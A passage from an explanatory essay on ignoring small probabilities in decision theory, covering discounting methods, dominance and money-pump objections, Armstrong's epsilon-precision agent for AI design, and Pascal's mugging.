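Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that agents *must* ignore very small probabilities, because otherwise they can give up everything they have for a prize they will almost certainly never get. If they were only permitted to ignore them, a player could still choose not to and pay a million dollars for the St Petersburg game. Monton sets his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of fifty tails in a row. Only games of up to fifty tosses then count, which makes the St Petersburg game worth $50, well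 over the price that Nicolaus Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay.

### Splitting outcomes until none are left

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one prize of $5 million, so a ticket's expected value is $5 however the outcomes are listed. If an agent lists the drawing of each ticket as a separate outcome, each outcome has a probability of one in a million, which is below Buffon's threshold. Outcome discounting then drops all of them, both sums in its formula are zero, and the ticket's value is undefined. If the agent lists only "my ticket wins" and "my ticket loses", outcome discounting drops only the win, and the ticket's value is zero.

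Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2024) shows that whether an act is allowed can depend on how its possible outcomes are listed. (In risk management, a *de minimis* risk is one small enough to ignore.) Suppose someone wants to drill into a wall to hang a picture. One in 10,000 houses of that age has asbestos in its walls. Half of these have blue asbestos and half have brown, and both kinds are equally harmful. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, a person who lists blue and brown asbestos separately gives each a probability of 1 in 20,000, so they ignore both and drill. A person who lists "asbestos" as a single outcome has to consider it and may decide not to drill.

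Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as the same if the agent has no preference between them. Blue and brown asbestos then count together, and the lottery has just two outcomes. But if the million tickets all carry different prizes, every outcome is again below the threshold. The agent could lower ε until some outcomes remain, but this fails if a dart can land on any point of a board and each point pays a different amount, because each point has probability zero. Such cases are less rare if small differences in value matter, though Kosonen notes that one might dismiss them as rare in practice. For example, a flood can cost thousands of slightly different amounts, and its victims would always prefer a smaller loss to a larger one. Someone has to group these amounts into bands, and the width of the bands can determine whether the flood counts.

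Another proposal is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less probable than some other outcome of the same action. This always leaves at least one outcome to consider. But in a lottery with a million different, equally probable prizes, the agent ignores none of them and calculates expected utility as usual.

Tail discounting handles splitting well because it adds up probabilities from each end of the ranking. With Buffon's threshold, the agent drops the 100 worst and the 100 best tickets of the million, whether she lists them singly or in groups.

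### Choosing an option that is worse in some states and better in none

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. A threshold can lead an agent to choose the dominated option. The simplest case is a free ticket that pays a million dollars in a state whose probability is below ε and nothing otherwise. Under all the methods, the ticket ranks equal to no ticket unless the agent has a way to break ties.

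In a reply to critics, Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, considers two actions with the following utilities:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second action | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the agent may ignore state 3, both actions are worth 1. He thinks a defender can accept this, since anyone entitled to ignore a state may also treat actions that differ only in that state as equivalent. A defender who cannot accept this can break the tie by expected utility, which selects the first action.

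Tie-breaking doesn't fix outcome discounting, because tickets A and B are not tied. Outcome discounting values A at $5.05 and B at $5.00. B gets the lower value because it pays $100 instead of $10 on number 50, which moves a probability of 0.01 from a prize that counts to one that the agent ignores.

Monton would have the agent remove dominated options before applying a threshold. Kosonen finds this combination ad hoc, and a small change in payoffs can also defeat it. If ticket B paid $9.99 instead of $10 on numbers 1 to 49, it would no longer dominate A, so the agent would not remove A. Outcome discounting would still favor A, even though B's expected value would be about $6.90, compared with $6.00 for A.

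State discounting ranks A and B correctly when one machine settles both tickets, but not when each ticket has its own machine. A state is then a pair of draws, and every pair that includes a $100 prize falls below the threshold. In the remaining pairs, A is worth $5.05 and B $5.00, so A ranks higher, although B gives at least as good a chance as A of reaching any given amount.

In another of Kosonen's examples, state discounting produces cyclic preferences. The machine again draws a number from 1 to 100, and ε is now 0.02.

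| Number drawn | Ticket X | Ticket Y | Ticket Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When the agent chooses between X and Y, numbers 1 and 2 have the same effect, so they form one state with probability 0.02, which is large enough to count. X is worth $20 and Y is worth $10. When she chooses between Y and Z, number 1 is a separate state with probability 0.01, so she ignores it, and Y beats Z by $10 to $1. When she chooses between Z and X, numbers 1 and 2 have different effects, so they are separate states and she ignores both. Z then beats X by $1 to nothing. She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

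She could avoid the circle by dividing the states once for all three tickets. Numbers 1 and 2 would then be separate states, so she would ignore both and take Y. But if someone withdrew Z, which she was not going to take, she would switch to X.

Monton answers objections of this kind by saying that expected utility theory has the same defect. A ticket that pays a million dollars if a dart hits one particular point has zero chance of winning and so zero expected utility, yet it dominates having no ticket. The cases are not quite alike, because an agent who ignores a single point on a dartboard gives up no expected value, but one who takes ticket A instead of B gives up 90 cents of it.

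Tail discounting avoids all these failures if the agent breaks ties by expected utility. Improving a prize can't lower a trimmed mean, and it doesn't matter which machine settles which ticket. Kosonen considers tail discounting one of the more plausible versions, but shows that it has problems when an agent makes several choices in a row, as the next case explains.

### Blindness to what lies below the threshold

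Tail discounting can lead an agent to accept a small chance of a huge loss. Suppose an agent with ε = 0.01 must choose between two gambles. The first gives a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing. The second gives a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. She ignores the best 1% and the worst 1% of each gamble's outcomes, which makes the first worth about 99 cents and the second worth $1. She therefore takes the second, although its expected value is about −$9,999. Kosonen points out that she would make the same choice however large the loss.

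The commuter would have a similar problem with Buffon's threshold. She would ignore a 1 in 12,000 chance of breaking her leg on each descent, and she would also ignore the same chance of a fatal fall. She would see no benefit in a handrail that made falls a thousand times rarer, because the chance of a fall counts as zero with or without it. Tie-breaking would lead her to accept the handrail if it were free and took no extra time, but not to walk even one second further for it.

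A defender can reply that a threshold is supposed to work this way. In his reply to critics, Martin Smith discusses another philosopher's example of a shopper choosing between two grocery stores. The road to the first passes some diplomatic buildings, so driving there slightly raises the chance of hitting a car carrying an envoy to urgent peace talks and thereby causing a nuclear war. If a war would kill five billion people and the extra chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss is 0.005 of a life, which could easily outweigh cheaper groceries. Smith thinks the decision should depend on prices and distances. If so, the shopper may ignore a sufficiently improbable outcome, however bad it is.

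An expected-utility maximizer can answer some of this without a threshold. The road to the second store also has remote dangers, and if the shopper has no reason to think one road riskier overall, the dangers roughly cancel, as they did for Ord and colleagues' dropped pencil. The example is difficult only because it assumes the first road really is riskier, and someone who was sure of that might reasonably take the other road. The handrail is harder to answer this way, because its benefit is known and nothing cancels it.

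### Where to put the threshold

The French mathematician Condorcet proposed a different threshold from Buffon's, 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and he thought nobody would worry about it. Monton's threshold is about 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's.

The choice of threshold has little effect on the value of the St Petersburg game. The number of lengths that count is log₂(1/ε), rounded down, so the game is worth $13 with Buffon's threshold, $17 with Condorcet's and $50 with Monton's. The effect is small because the prize only doubles from one length to the next. If the prize is 4ⁿ dollars instead, length n contributes 2ⁿ dollars, and the first N lengths contribute 2^(N+1) − 2 dollars in total. The game is then worth $16,382 with Buffon's threshold, $262,142 with Condorcet's and more than $2 quadrillion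 with Monton's.

Monton accepts that the threshold is subjective within reason. Kosonen thinks this may be acceptable for an individual's own preferences, but less so for questions about which outcomes are better for everyone. For example, two officials who agree on how likely a dam is to burst and how much damage that would do could still disagree on whether to strengthen it, only because their thresholds differ. Some risk managers tie the threshold to the risks that people already run in daily life. But those risks vary from place to place, and people don't always ignore them.

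Martin Smith finds this less difficult. He treats the threshold as one more input to the theory, like the agent's utilities, and thinks that judgments about particular cases can help determine it. For example, someone who is willing to drive to the pharmacy but not to ignore asbestos has narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

But no choice of threshold completely removes the original problem. If ε is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion and utility has no limit, the agent still gives up any certain good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize. That seems hardly more sensible than doing so for a slightly smaller chance. Making the threshold vague makes the change at the boundary less sudden, but the agent still accepts such gambles when the chance is clearly above the threshold.

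### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

The philosophers Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson conclude in *Against the de minimis principle* (2020) that a theory of how people should decide should not include a threshold. They argue that the principle either recommends ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as a person's certain death, or is unusable by ordinary agents, who have limited information and reasoning ability.

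An agent who ignores small probabilities might ignore a death that is sure to happen if the agent splits it into many possible outcomes. Suppose an act is sure to kill someone within a day, and the death is equally likely to come at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the probability of death in any given second is below 1 in 10,000, and an agent who lists each second as a separate outcome may ignore them all.

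She can avoid this by grouping all the deaths together, but only if she recognizes that they belong together. For less obvious disasters, she would have to work through the many ways each could happen, which is R2D1's problem again. She also needs to know whether their total probability is above or below the threshold. Even if the commuter goes down the steps every morning of her life, she won't make enough descents to learn whether she falls once in 8,000 or once in 12,000.

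Tail discounting did best on the earlier objections but does especially badly here. The agent has to rank an action's outcomes by value before she can cut off the ends, so she can't use it to narrow down which outcomes to consider. Kosonen's suggestion of grouping outcomes by preference has the same drawback. Both methods change what the agent should choose but save her little or no work.

Martin Smith would not regard this as a serious loss. He thinks the main reason to ignore small risks is that considering them can lead to the wrong decision, even for an agent with unlimited time. This answers the part of the dilemma about limited agents, but only for a theory of ideal rationality. A planner that needs a shorter list of consequences still needs a rule it can apply in the time available.

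### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith rejects probability as the test of which risks to ignore. He compares two ways of helping a friend with a headache. Most people would drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, despite a small chance of killing someone on the way. They would refuse to get the same pills by entering an innocent person in a lottery that kills the holder of one marked ticket, however many tickets it had. Suppose the drive kills someone once in ten million trips and the lottery has a billion tickets. Any probability threshold that lets us ignore the risk of a fatal crash also lets us ignore the risk of death in the lottery, which is a hundred times smaller.

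He argues that the two deaths differ because a fatal crash would call for an explanation, such as failed brakes or someone running into the road. The marked ticket could come up without anything having gone wrong, because some ticket had to. He calls a risk measured in this way a *normic risk*, and says that an agent may ignore states that are sufficiently *abnormal*, meaning that they would need a special explanation given the agent's evidence.

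Abnormality comes in whole-number ranks, written ab, from 0 for the most normal possibilities up to infinity for the impossible. An agent ignores the states with a rank above a threshold t and weighs the others by probability as usual:

NDEU(A) = Σ Pr(S | ψ)·u(A, S),

where A is an action, S is a state, and ψ says that none of the ignored states occurs. Probabilities add up, but ranks follow a different rule:

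ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y).

To explain why one of two things happened, it is enough to explain the easier one.

In the million-ticket lottery, some ticket is sure to win, so "ticket 1 wins or ticket 2 wins or …" has rank 0. By the rule above, at least one ticket's winning must have rank 0, and since all the tickets are equally normal, they all do. The agent therefore ignores none of them, however she lists them, and values a ticket at its expected $5. Splitting the asbestos risk by color doesn't let her ignore all of it either, because if "blue or brown" is too normal to ignore, at least one of the two colors is as well. The split can still change an action's value somewhat, because one of the parts may be abnormal enough to drop, but Smith proves that dividing the outcomes further eventually makes no difference.

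The judgment about the two headaches is open to challenge. If a billion people each had a friend with a headache, driving would kill about a hundred people and the lotteries about one. Someone who cares only about how many people die should therefore prefer the lottery.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that the new rule lets people ignore risks that are severe or would be cheap to deal with. Their examples are high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that building materials can release, and early Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A high radon level in one building isn't hard to explain just because levels are low on average, but it would be if tests had found the materials safe. Someone planning a trip may ignore Lyme disease if they have no symptoms and no known tick bite, but a tick bite would change that. This answers the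 examples, but Smith concedes that his rule can still let people ignore an extremely severe outcome. A burst reactor vessel would take a lot of explaining because it would mean that something nuclear designers relied on was wrong, and that is why they have to consider it.

Smith leaves a further problem open. Twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. Each has passed careful tests, so its failure would call for an explanation. Since a disjunction is only as abnormal as its most normal part, the roof's collapse is as abnormal as the failure of a single support, and someone deciding whether to move in may be able to ignore the possibility of a collapse. Yet if each support independently had a 2% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse would be 33%. With a stricter threshold t, the person would have to consider the collapse, but Smith admits that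 changing the threshold just for such cases would look ad hoc.

His rule also leaves the value of the St Petersburg game infinite. On each flip of a fair coin, heads and tails are equally normal, so both have rank 0. The rank of a run of flips is the sum of the ranks of its flips, each conditional on the flips before it, so every run also has rank 0. The coin is fair by stipulation, so this holds even for a run of fifty tails, which would make most people suspect the coin. The agent therefore ignores none of the prizes, and she would need some other reason to refuse to pay a million dollars to play, such as an upper limit on her utility.

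## An agent with a probability cutoff: what happens over many choices

Probability thresholds are easiest to defend for one-time gambles, like the St Petersburg game, but most risks recur. For example, the chance of dying on a single car trip is tiny, yet people who don't think about it still fasten their seat belts.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay about whether to give up a great deal for tiny chances of enormous payoffs, takes up this example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They put the risk of death at about one in a million per 500 miles of driving. A ten-mile trip then carries a risk of one in 50 million, far below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so a driver who applies that threshold to each trip never has a reason to buckle up. But if she drives 12,000 miles a year for sixty years, her total risk is about 1 in 700. (The essay gives lifetime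 odds of 1 in 100, which would take five million miles at the rate it quotes. Either figure is well above the threshold.)

An expected-utility maximizer doesn't have this problem. Suppose a belt halves the risk and takes two seconds to fasten, and the driver has forty years left to live. On a ten-mile trip, the belt saves her an expected 12.6 seconds of life. Over 72,000 such trips, the expected life saved and the time spent fastening the belt are both 72,000 times larger, so she gets the same answer whether she considers one trip or all of them. An agent with a threshold counts the belt's benefit on each trip as zero, so adding up the benefits over 72,000 trips also gives zero.

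Applying a cutoff to each choice can also lead an agent to accept the long shots the cutoff was supposed to rule out. In a case Kosonen calls Discounter's Ruin, an agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 0.995%. She accepts a 1% chance of $10 that otherwise costs her a cent. If she wins, she can swap the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, with a loss of $10 otherwise. If she wins again, she can swap the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million, with a loss of $10,000 otherwise. She accepts every gamble, because each is worth about nine times what she gives up for it and its 1% chance of winning is just above her cutoff. Together they give her a one in a million chance of $10 million and a loss in every other case. If she had judged the sequence as a whole, the only outcome above her cutoff would have been the loss of a cent, and she would have refused.

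### Which choices belong together

Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton both answer such problems by saying that an agent should evaluate similar choices together, though Monton doesn't say how. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests treating seat belt use as a policy and applying the threshold to the policy's total risk. This solves the driver's problem if everyone agrees on what the policy covers.

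The essay extends the idea to groups, so that a small donation counts as part of everyone's joint effort. A commenter objects that a driver has a special reason to group her own trips, because if she accepts an argument against wearing a seat belt today, she will accept it tomorrow too. She has much less influence over what other people do.

For a manufacturer, it matters a great deal whether a probability threshold applies to each attempt, each car's working life or the whole fleet. Suppose that overtaking on a certain kind of road causes a fatal crash once in 20,000 attempts. A self-driving car that applies Buffon's threshold to each attempt ignores the danger, and after 10,000 attempts it has a 39% chance of having crashed. If the car applies the threshold to its whole working life, it takes the danger into account. But if each car overtakes there only once in its life, even the lifetime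 risk is below the threshold, and a fleet of a million cars will still have about fifty crashes. The company should therefore apply any threshold to the fleet, since it chooses one policy for all the cars.

### The ε-precision agent

In *New(ish) AI control ideas*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) collected proposals for making AI systems safe. One of them, *Anti-Pascaline agent*, describes an agent that applies its cutoff once, to a policy for everything it will ever do.

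For each policy M, the agent works out the probability distribution of its utility u and finds two limits. The upper limit H is the lowest value that u exceeds with probability at most ε, and the lower limit L is the highest value that u falls short of with probability at most ε:

P(u > H | M) ≤ ε and P(u < L | M) ≤ ε.

The agent then *clips* the utility to this range, treating anything above H as worth H and anything below L as worth L. Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest expected clipped utility.

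Tail discounting removes the best and worst outcomes and scales up the probabilities of the rest, whereas clipping keeps the extreme outcomes' probabilities and changes only their values. Statisticians call the mean after clipping a winsorized mean. In the St Petersburg game with Buffon's threshold, H is $16,384, because the chance of winning more than that is 1 in 16,384. The fourteen shortest game lengths contribute $1 each. All longer games together count as a 1 in 16,384 chance of $16,384, which adds $1. The game is therefore worth $15, compared with about $13.36 under tail discounting.

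One commenter on the proposal questioned whether such an agent has the utility function its designers gave it. With ε = 1%, it will refuse to pay 1 unit for a 0.5% chance of 400, although the expected payoff is 2. In standard decision theory, a utility of 400 *means* that the agent would accept such a bet, so the commenter argued that the designers should assign a smaller number. Armstrong answered that people hold firm values about everyday events and much vaguer ones about extreme cases. Any fixed upper limit on utility would be arbitrary, while his limits depend on what each policy makes reasonably likely. The commenter also suspected that the agent's preferences would be circular, but its preferences between complete policies can't be, because it gives each policy a single number.

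### Seven coupon worlds

No realistic agent can examine every policy for the rest of its existence, so Armstrong asks what happens if the agent delegates its decisions to a short-sighted subagent, which applies a cutoff to each choice separately. The main agent chooses the subagent's cutoff. Armstrong shows that it may want a cutoff lower than its own, so that small chances can add up, but it may also want the same cutoff or a higher one.

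His examples use coupons that pay 1 with a stated probability, and double coupons that pay 2. Each costs ε², just enough to break ties. The table uses ε = 1% for the main agent, so a coupon costs 0.0001.

| World | What the subagent may buy | Chance of any win if it buys everything | What the main agent wants | Cutoff for the subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | A 0.75% coupon | 0.75% | Buy nothing | 1% |
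| W2 | A 1.5% coupon | 1.5% | Buy it | 1% |
| W3 | A 0.75% coupon, offered twice | 1.49% | Buy both | Below 0.75% |
| W4 | A 1.5% coupon, offered with probability ½ | 0.75% | Buy nothing | Above 1.5% |
| W5 | A 1.5% coupon or a double 1.5% coupon, each with probability ½ | 1.5% | Buy either | 1% |
| W6 | A 0.75% coupon or a double 1.5% coupon, each with probability ½ | 1.125% | Buy either | Below 0.75% |
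| W7 | A 0.75% coupon or a double 1.05% coupon, each with probability ½ | 0.9% | Buy nothing | Above 1.05% |

(The post says that the cutoff has to fall below 0.75ε "in W2", but this must be a slip for W3. The coupon in W2 pays with probability 1.5ε, so a subagent with a cutoff of ε already buys it.)

W3 is the seat belt problem. With a cutoff of 1%, the subagent ignores the 0.75% chance of winning in each choice, so it refuses both times. The main agent considers both choices together and sees a 1.49% chance of winning something. That is above the cutoff, so it wants a more sensitive subagent.

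W4 works the other way. Before anyone knows whether the offer will come, buying gives only a 0.75% chance of winning, and the main agent ignores it. When the subagent decides, the offer has arrived and the chance is 1.5%, so a subagent with the same cutoff buys. The main agent prevents this by giving the subagent a cutoff above 1.5%. If the main agent could reconsider its policy when the offer arrived, it would favor buying too.

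The last three worlds show the effect of clipping. In W5, the chance of winning more than 1 is only 0.75%, so the main agent treats the double coupon as if it paid 1. It still wants the subagent to buy, because the chance of winning anything is 1.5%. In W6, a subagent with a 1% cutoff would refuse the ordinary coupon and buy the double one. The resulting 0.75% chance of winning is worth nothing to the main agent, so the subagent must buy both kinds or neither. The main agent prefers both, which together give a 1.125% chance. In W7, even buying both kinds gives only a 0.9% chance, which is also worth nothing to the main agent.

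A commenter suggested that the agent could avoid its own cutoff by creating an "insurance company", a subagent that buys improbable rewards from other subagents at a fair price. This would help in W3, because a short-sighted subagent would buy each coupon to resell it for a guaranteed profit. But that subagent would also buy the coupons in W1, where the main agent wants it to buy nothing. When the main agent chooses a whole policy itself, it has already added up the chances, so the insurer adds nothing.

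### Information that doesn't affect the stakes

In W4, news that an offer had arrived changed what the agent wanted. Armstrong proves that facts with no bearing on utility don't have this effect, so learning them gives the agent no reason to distrust its later self. If the agent designs successors that will learn such a fact before they act, and they choose complete policies as it does, it will give them its own decision rule, perhaps with a different way of breaking ties.

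The proof replaces the fact with a random number. Let X be the irrelevant fact, such as whether a coin in another room landed on heads, and let M be the policy the agent would choose, which might prescribe different actions depending on X. The agent can generate random numbers, so it can construct a second policy, M′, that uses a private random draw with the same odds wherever M uses X. Neither the coin nor the draw affects utility, so M′ has the same distribution of utility as M, the same limits L and H, and the same clipped expectation. M′ is therefore just as good as M, and it prescribes the same behavior whatever X is.

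A successor that learns whether X is true faces the same problem as before, so M′ is still among its best policies whichever answer it gets. If both possible successors break ties in favor of M′, they follow it and together do what the original agent wanted. The agent can't be sure of this when the news is relevant, such as the arrival of the offer in W4.

### Paying to end up where you started

An agent that predictably changes its mind is vulnerable to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but leave it worse off for certain. Kosonen shows that, in the St Petersburg case above, such trades exist for every method of ignoring small probabilities, including outcome discounting and tail discounting.

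The methods are vulnerable because they violate *Independence*, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Under this axiom, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when each is part of a larger lottery that is otherwise the same. A cutoff breaks this rule because putting a gamble inside a larger lottery shrinks the gamble's probabilities, and some may fall below ε.

An agent with a cutoff of 1% holds a ticket that has a 1.5% chance of coming up, and if it does, she gets a 50% chance of $1,000. Her overall chance of winning is 0.75%, so she values the ticket at nothing. For a fee of 25 cents, a trader offers to change the prize to a certain $100 if the ticket comes up. She accepts, because a 1.5% chance of $100 is above her cutoff. If the ticket then comes up, the trader offers to exchange her $100 for a 50% chance of $1,000. That is worth $500 to her, so she accepts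 again. She now has the same prize the original ticket would have given her, but she has paid 25 cents. If the ticket doesn't come up, she has still lost the 25 cents. An expected-utility maximizer would have refused the first trade, because the original ticket was worth $7.50 and the new one only $1.50.

### Looking ahead

This agent lost money because she considered each trade separately. She can avoid the loss by *backward induction*, which means working out what she will choose later and taking it into account now. Before the first trade, she would foresee the second, realize that the two together would cost her 25 cents and gain her nothing, and refuse the first.

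But another sequence of choices exploits an agent who does look ahead. Suppose she uses tail discounting with a 1% cutoff and holds a gamble that depends on an event with a 2% chance of happening. If the event doesn't happen, she gets $1. If it does, a coin flip decides whether she gets $1 or loses $1 million. This is the gamble from the St Petersburg case, which tail discounting values at $1 because it ignores the overall 1% chance of the loss.

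The trader tells her that if the event happens, he will offer to cancel the coin flip, and she will get nothing instead. For half a cent now, he will promise not to make that offer. She knows she would accept it, because by then the chance of losing a million would be 50%. So if she doesn't pay, she has the safer gamble, a 98% chance of $1 and otherwise nothing, which she values at about 99 cents. Paying leaves her with the original gamble, worth 99.5 cents after the fee, so she pays.

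If she had refused both offers, she would have kept the same gamble and been half a cent better off whatever happened. She also paid to prevent herself from calling off a million-dollar coin flip.

### Sticking to a plan

The agent could instead be *resolute*. She makes the best plan at the start, which is to refuse both offers, and sticks to it. The trader then gets nothing from her. But if the event happens, her plan requires her to go through with an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of a dollar, although she could walk away at no cost.

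A defender can say that plans exist to make people do things they would otherwise avoid. Kosonen doesn't think this defense is enough, because the loss can be as large, and as close to certain, as one likes. For example, if the event has a 1.01% chance and leads to the loss 99% of the time, the overall chance of the loss is just under 1%. The same plan still ranks best, and it commits the agent to near-certain ruin once the event has happened. Even an agent who isn't normally resolute would accept a free chance to lock in this plan beforehand.

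The ε-precision agent is resolute, since it chooses one policy and never reconsiders. With ε = 1%, it values refusing both offers at $1, paying the fee at 99.5 cents, and accepting the cancellation at 98 cents. It therefore refuses both, so the trader can't exploit it, but it has to go through with the coin flip. Choosing a whole policy at once makes its earlier and later choices consistent, but it doesn't make the later choice any more sensible.

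Some narrower rules are meant to avoid both results. One forbids choices that lead to a plan the agent wouldn't pick if she could choose among all plans directly. In the million-dollar case, both paying and not paying lead to such a plan, so the rule doesn't help her choose. Another forbids paying for something she could have kept for free. Under this rule, she declines to pay the fee and later accepts the cancellation, which seems reasonable. But Kosonen shows that in a version with three options, an agent who follows this rule pays twice as much as she needs to. A third rule forbids every plan that the agent could have had for less money. This fixes the three-option case, but a trader can defeat this rule too by changing the probabilities slightly.

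### How much the pumps prove

Some defenders deny that the agent gave anything up, because given what she would choose later, she could never have kept the original gamble for free. Kosonen replies that her own preferences made that option unavailable, and that the money pump is an argument against those preferences.

Expected-utility maximizers whose utilities have no upper limit can be exploited too, because they violate versions of Independence for infinite lotteries. To exploit an agent with a cutoff, a trader must know the cutoff and be able to arrange the right events, which is a larger worry for software that many people can probe than for a commuter. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales sets out a broader argument that builds on such trades. On this argument, an agent who doesn't maximize expected utility can be traded into a guaranteed loss, so we should expect advanced AI systems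 to behave as if they maximize it. This would count against building a lasting cutoff into such a system, but a designer might accept an occasional small loss to a trader to avoid a system that risks everything on a very unlikely outcome.

A different money pump exploits the threshold's abrupt cutoff. Under Buffon's threshold, an agent values a 1 in 10,001 chance of $10 million at nothing and a 1 in 10,000 chance at $1,000. She would pay $900 to move from the first to the second, although this adds only about ten cents of expected value. Kosonen considers this pump less serious, since the agent at least gets something for her money. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends reducing the weight of probabilities gradually as they approach the threshold, as Monton has also suggested. This makes the jump in value smaller for a given prize, but a trader may be able to restore the jump by offering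 a larger prize.

### The cost in computation

Planners prune outcomes to save work, and a cutoff on whole policies loses much of that saving. Suppose an agent will receive forty unrelated offers, each of which it can accept or refuse. An expected-utility maximizer whose gains simply add up can judge each offer separately, which takes forty calculations. An ε-precision agent can't, because the value of one coupon depends on which others it buys, as in W3. In the worst case, it has to compare 2⁴⁰ policies, over a trillion, and work out the distribution of total utility for each. (If the coupons are all alike, it only has to decide how many to buy.)

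Backward induction takes less computation, because the agent can often solve the later choices once and reuse the answers. But the agent still has to foresee every offer that matters, and in the million-dollar case the trader exploits that foresight.

A simple compromise is to divide the threshold among the choices. With a total allowance of 1 in 10,000 and 72,000 trips, the driver may ignore a risk on one trip only if it is below 1 in 720 million. The risk on a ten-mile drive is 1 in 50 million, well above that cutoff, so she fastens her belt. The chance that at least one of the ignored risks occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so it stays within her allowance. But she has to know roughly how many trips she will make. The method also only lowers the cutoff, so it makes the mistake worse in W4 and W7, where the main agent wants a less sensitive subagent.

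*Bounding the Long Tail* (2026) proposes giving AI agents a probability threshold, along with limits on utility and calibrated probabilities, to stop people from exploiting them with tiny chances of vast rewards. It also aims for stable preferences, but an agent that screens each decision separately is open to the trades described above. An agent that screens whole policies has to do the larger calculation and keep to plans like the one with the coin flip. A tight enough limit on utility would already stop tiny chances of vast rewards from dominating the agent's decisions, making the threshold largely unnecessary.

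## Pascal's mugging: claims that lie outside known physics

The gambles in the last section came with stated odds. In *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger makes an offer that depends on powers known physics does not allow, and the agent has to work out the odds herself. Both filters seem to exclude the offer, since known physics rules out what he claims and, even if it didn't, he would almost certainly be lying. But he can make the promise as large as he likes.

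### A threat and a promise

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger says that our world is a computer simulation and that, unless he gets the money, he will use magic powers from outside it to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is much larger again, yet a very short program can compute it.

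Most people would dismiss the mugger's claim. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculates expected utilities and acts on the result, because its code would contain no check for absurd answers.

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with a promise. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that an agent can deal with threats by committing herself to ignore all blackmail, but that this commitment gives her no reason to turn down a gift.

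Bostrom's mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal instead. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him, and he values every further happy day equally, without limit. The mugger says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite reward. Pascal thinks there is 1 chance in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger has such powers and will keep whatever promise he makes. If the mugger promises 10 quadrillion happy days, the expected gain is

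10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ − 1 = 0 days,

so Pascal has no reason to accept. If he promises 1,000 quadrillion, it is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days,

and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Pascal's mistake may be that he names one probability for every promise before hearing how large it is. Earlier in the conversation he was more careful, giving the mugger perhaps 1 chance in 1,000 of coming back with 100 livres but a much lower chance of coming back with 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. If Pascal had kept reasoning this way and given the larger promise a hundredth of the probability he gave the smaller one, he would have broken even again.

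The mugging therefore depends on whether the stakes can grow faster than a reasonable person's doubt. A common formal version of Occam's razor, the *simplicity prior*, implies that they can. Under this prior, a hypothesis's probability halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts with a probability of about one in a million.

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in a later post, *Pascal's Muggle*, that Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause trouble under this rule. He would readily give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸. Even a promise to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives is harmless if the story takes more than 332 bits to specify, because 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a mugger can promise to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) lives. To be improbable enough to offset that, his story would need more than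 a googol bits, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The hypothesis is much shorter than that, because the number can be described in a short phrase, "ten to the power of a googol".

### Why known physics does not settle the matter

The agent might reply that nobody can save a googolplex people, because the laws of nature don't allow it. But as with the nuclear safety arguments, that gives a probability of zero only if her physics is right and complete. Suppose she thinks there is 1 chance in 10³⁰ that it is incomplete in just the way the mugger needs and that he will keep his word. The expected number of lives saved is

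10⁻³⁰ × 10^(10¹⁰⁰) = 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 30),

which is still, for any practical purpose, a googolplex.

More experiments would not help much in testing the mugger's claim. He says that the laws we observe describe the inside of a simulation, and that the computer running it is in a universe with other laws. Our measurements would be the same whether or not he is right. If the person he is mugging assigned his claim a probability of exactly zero, Bayes' rule could never raise it, so she would have to keep denying his powers whatever he did in front of her.

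Another reply is that he is just as likely to kill a googolplex people if she pays. The two possibilities would then cancel, as the possible effects did in Ord and colleagues' dropped pencil example. Yudkowsky answers that with stakes this large they would have to cancel exactly. People are at least slightly more likely to do what they promise than to do the reverse. If paying raises the probability of the rescue by just 10⁻⁵⁰ more than it raises the probability of the massacre, the expected gain is 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 50) lives.

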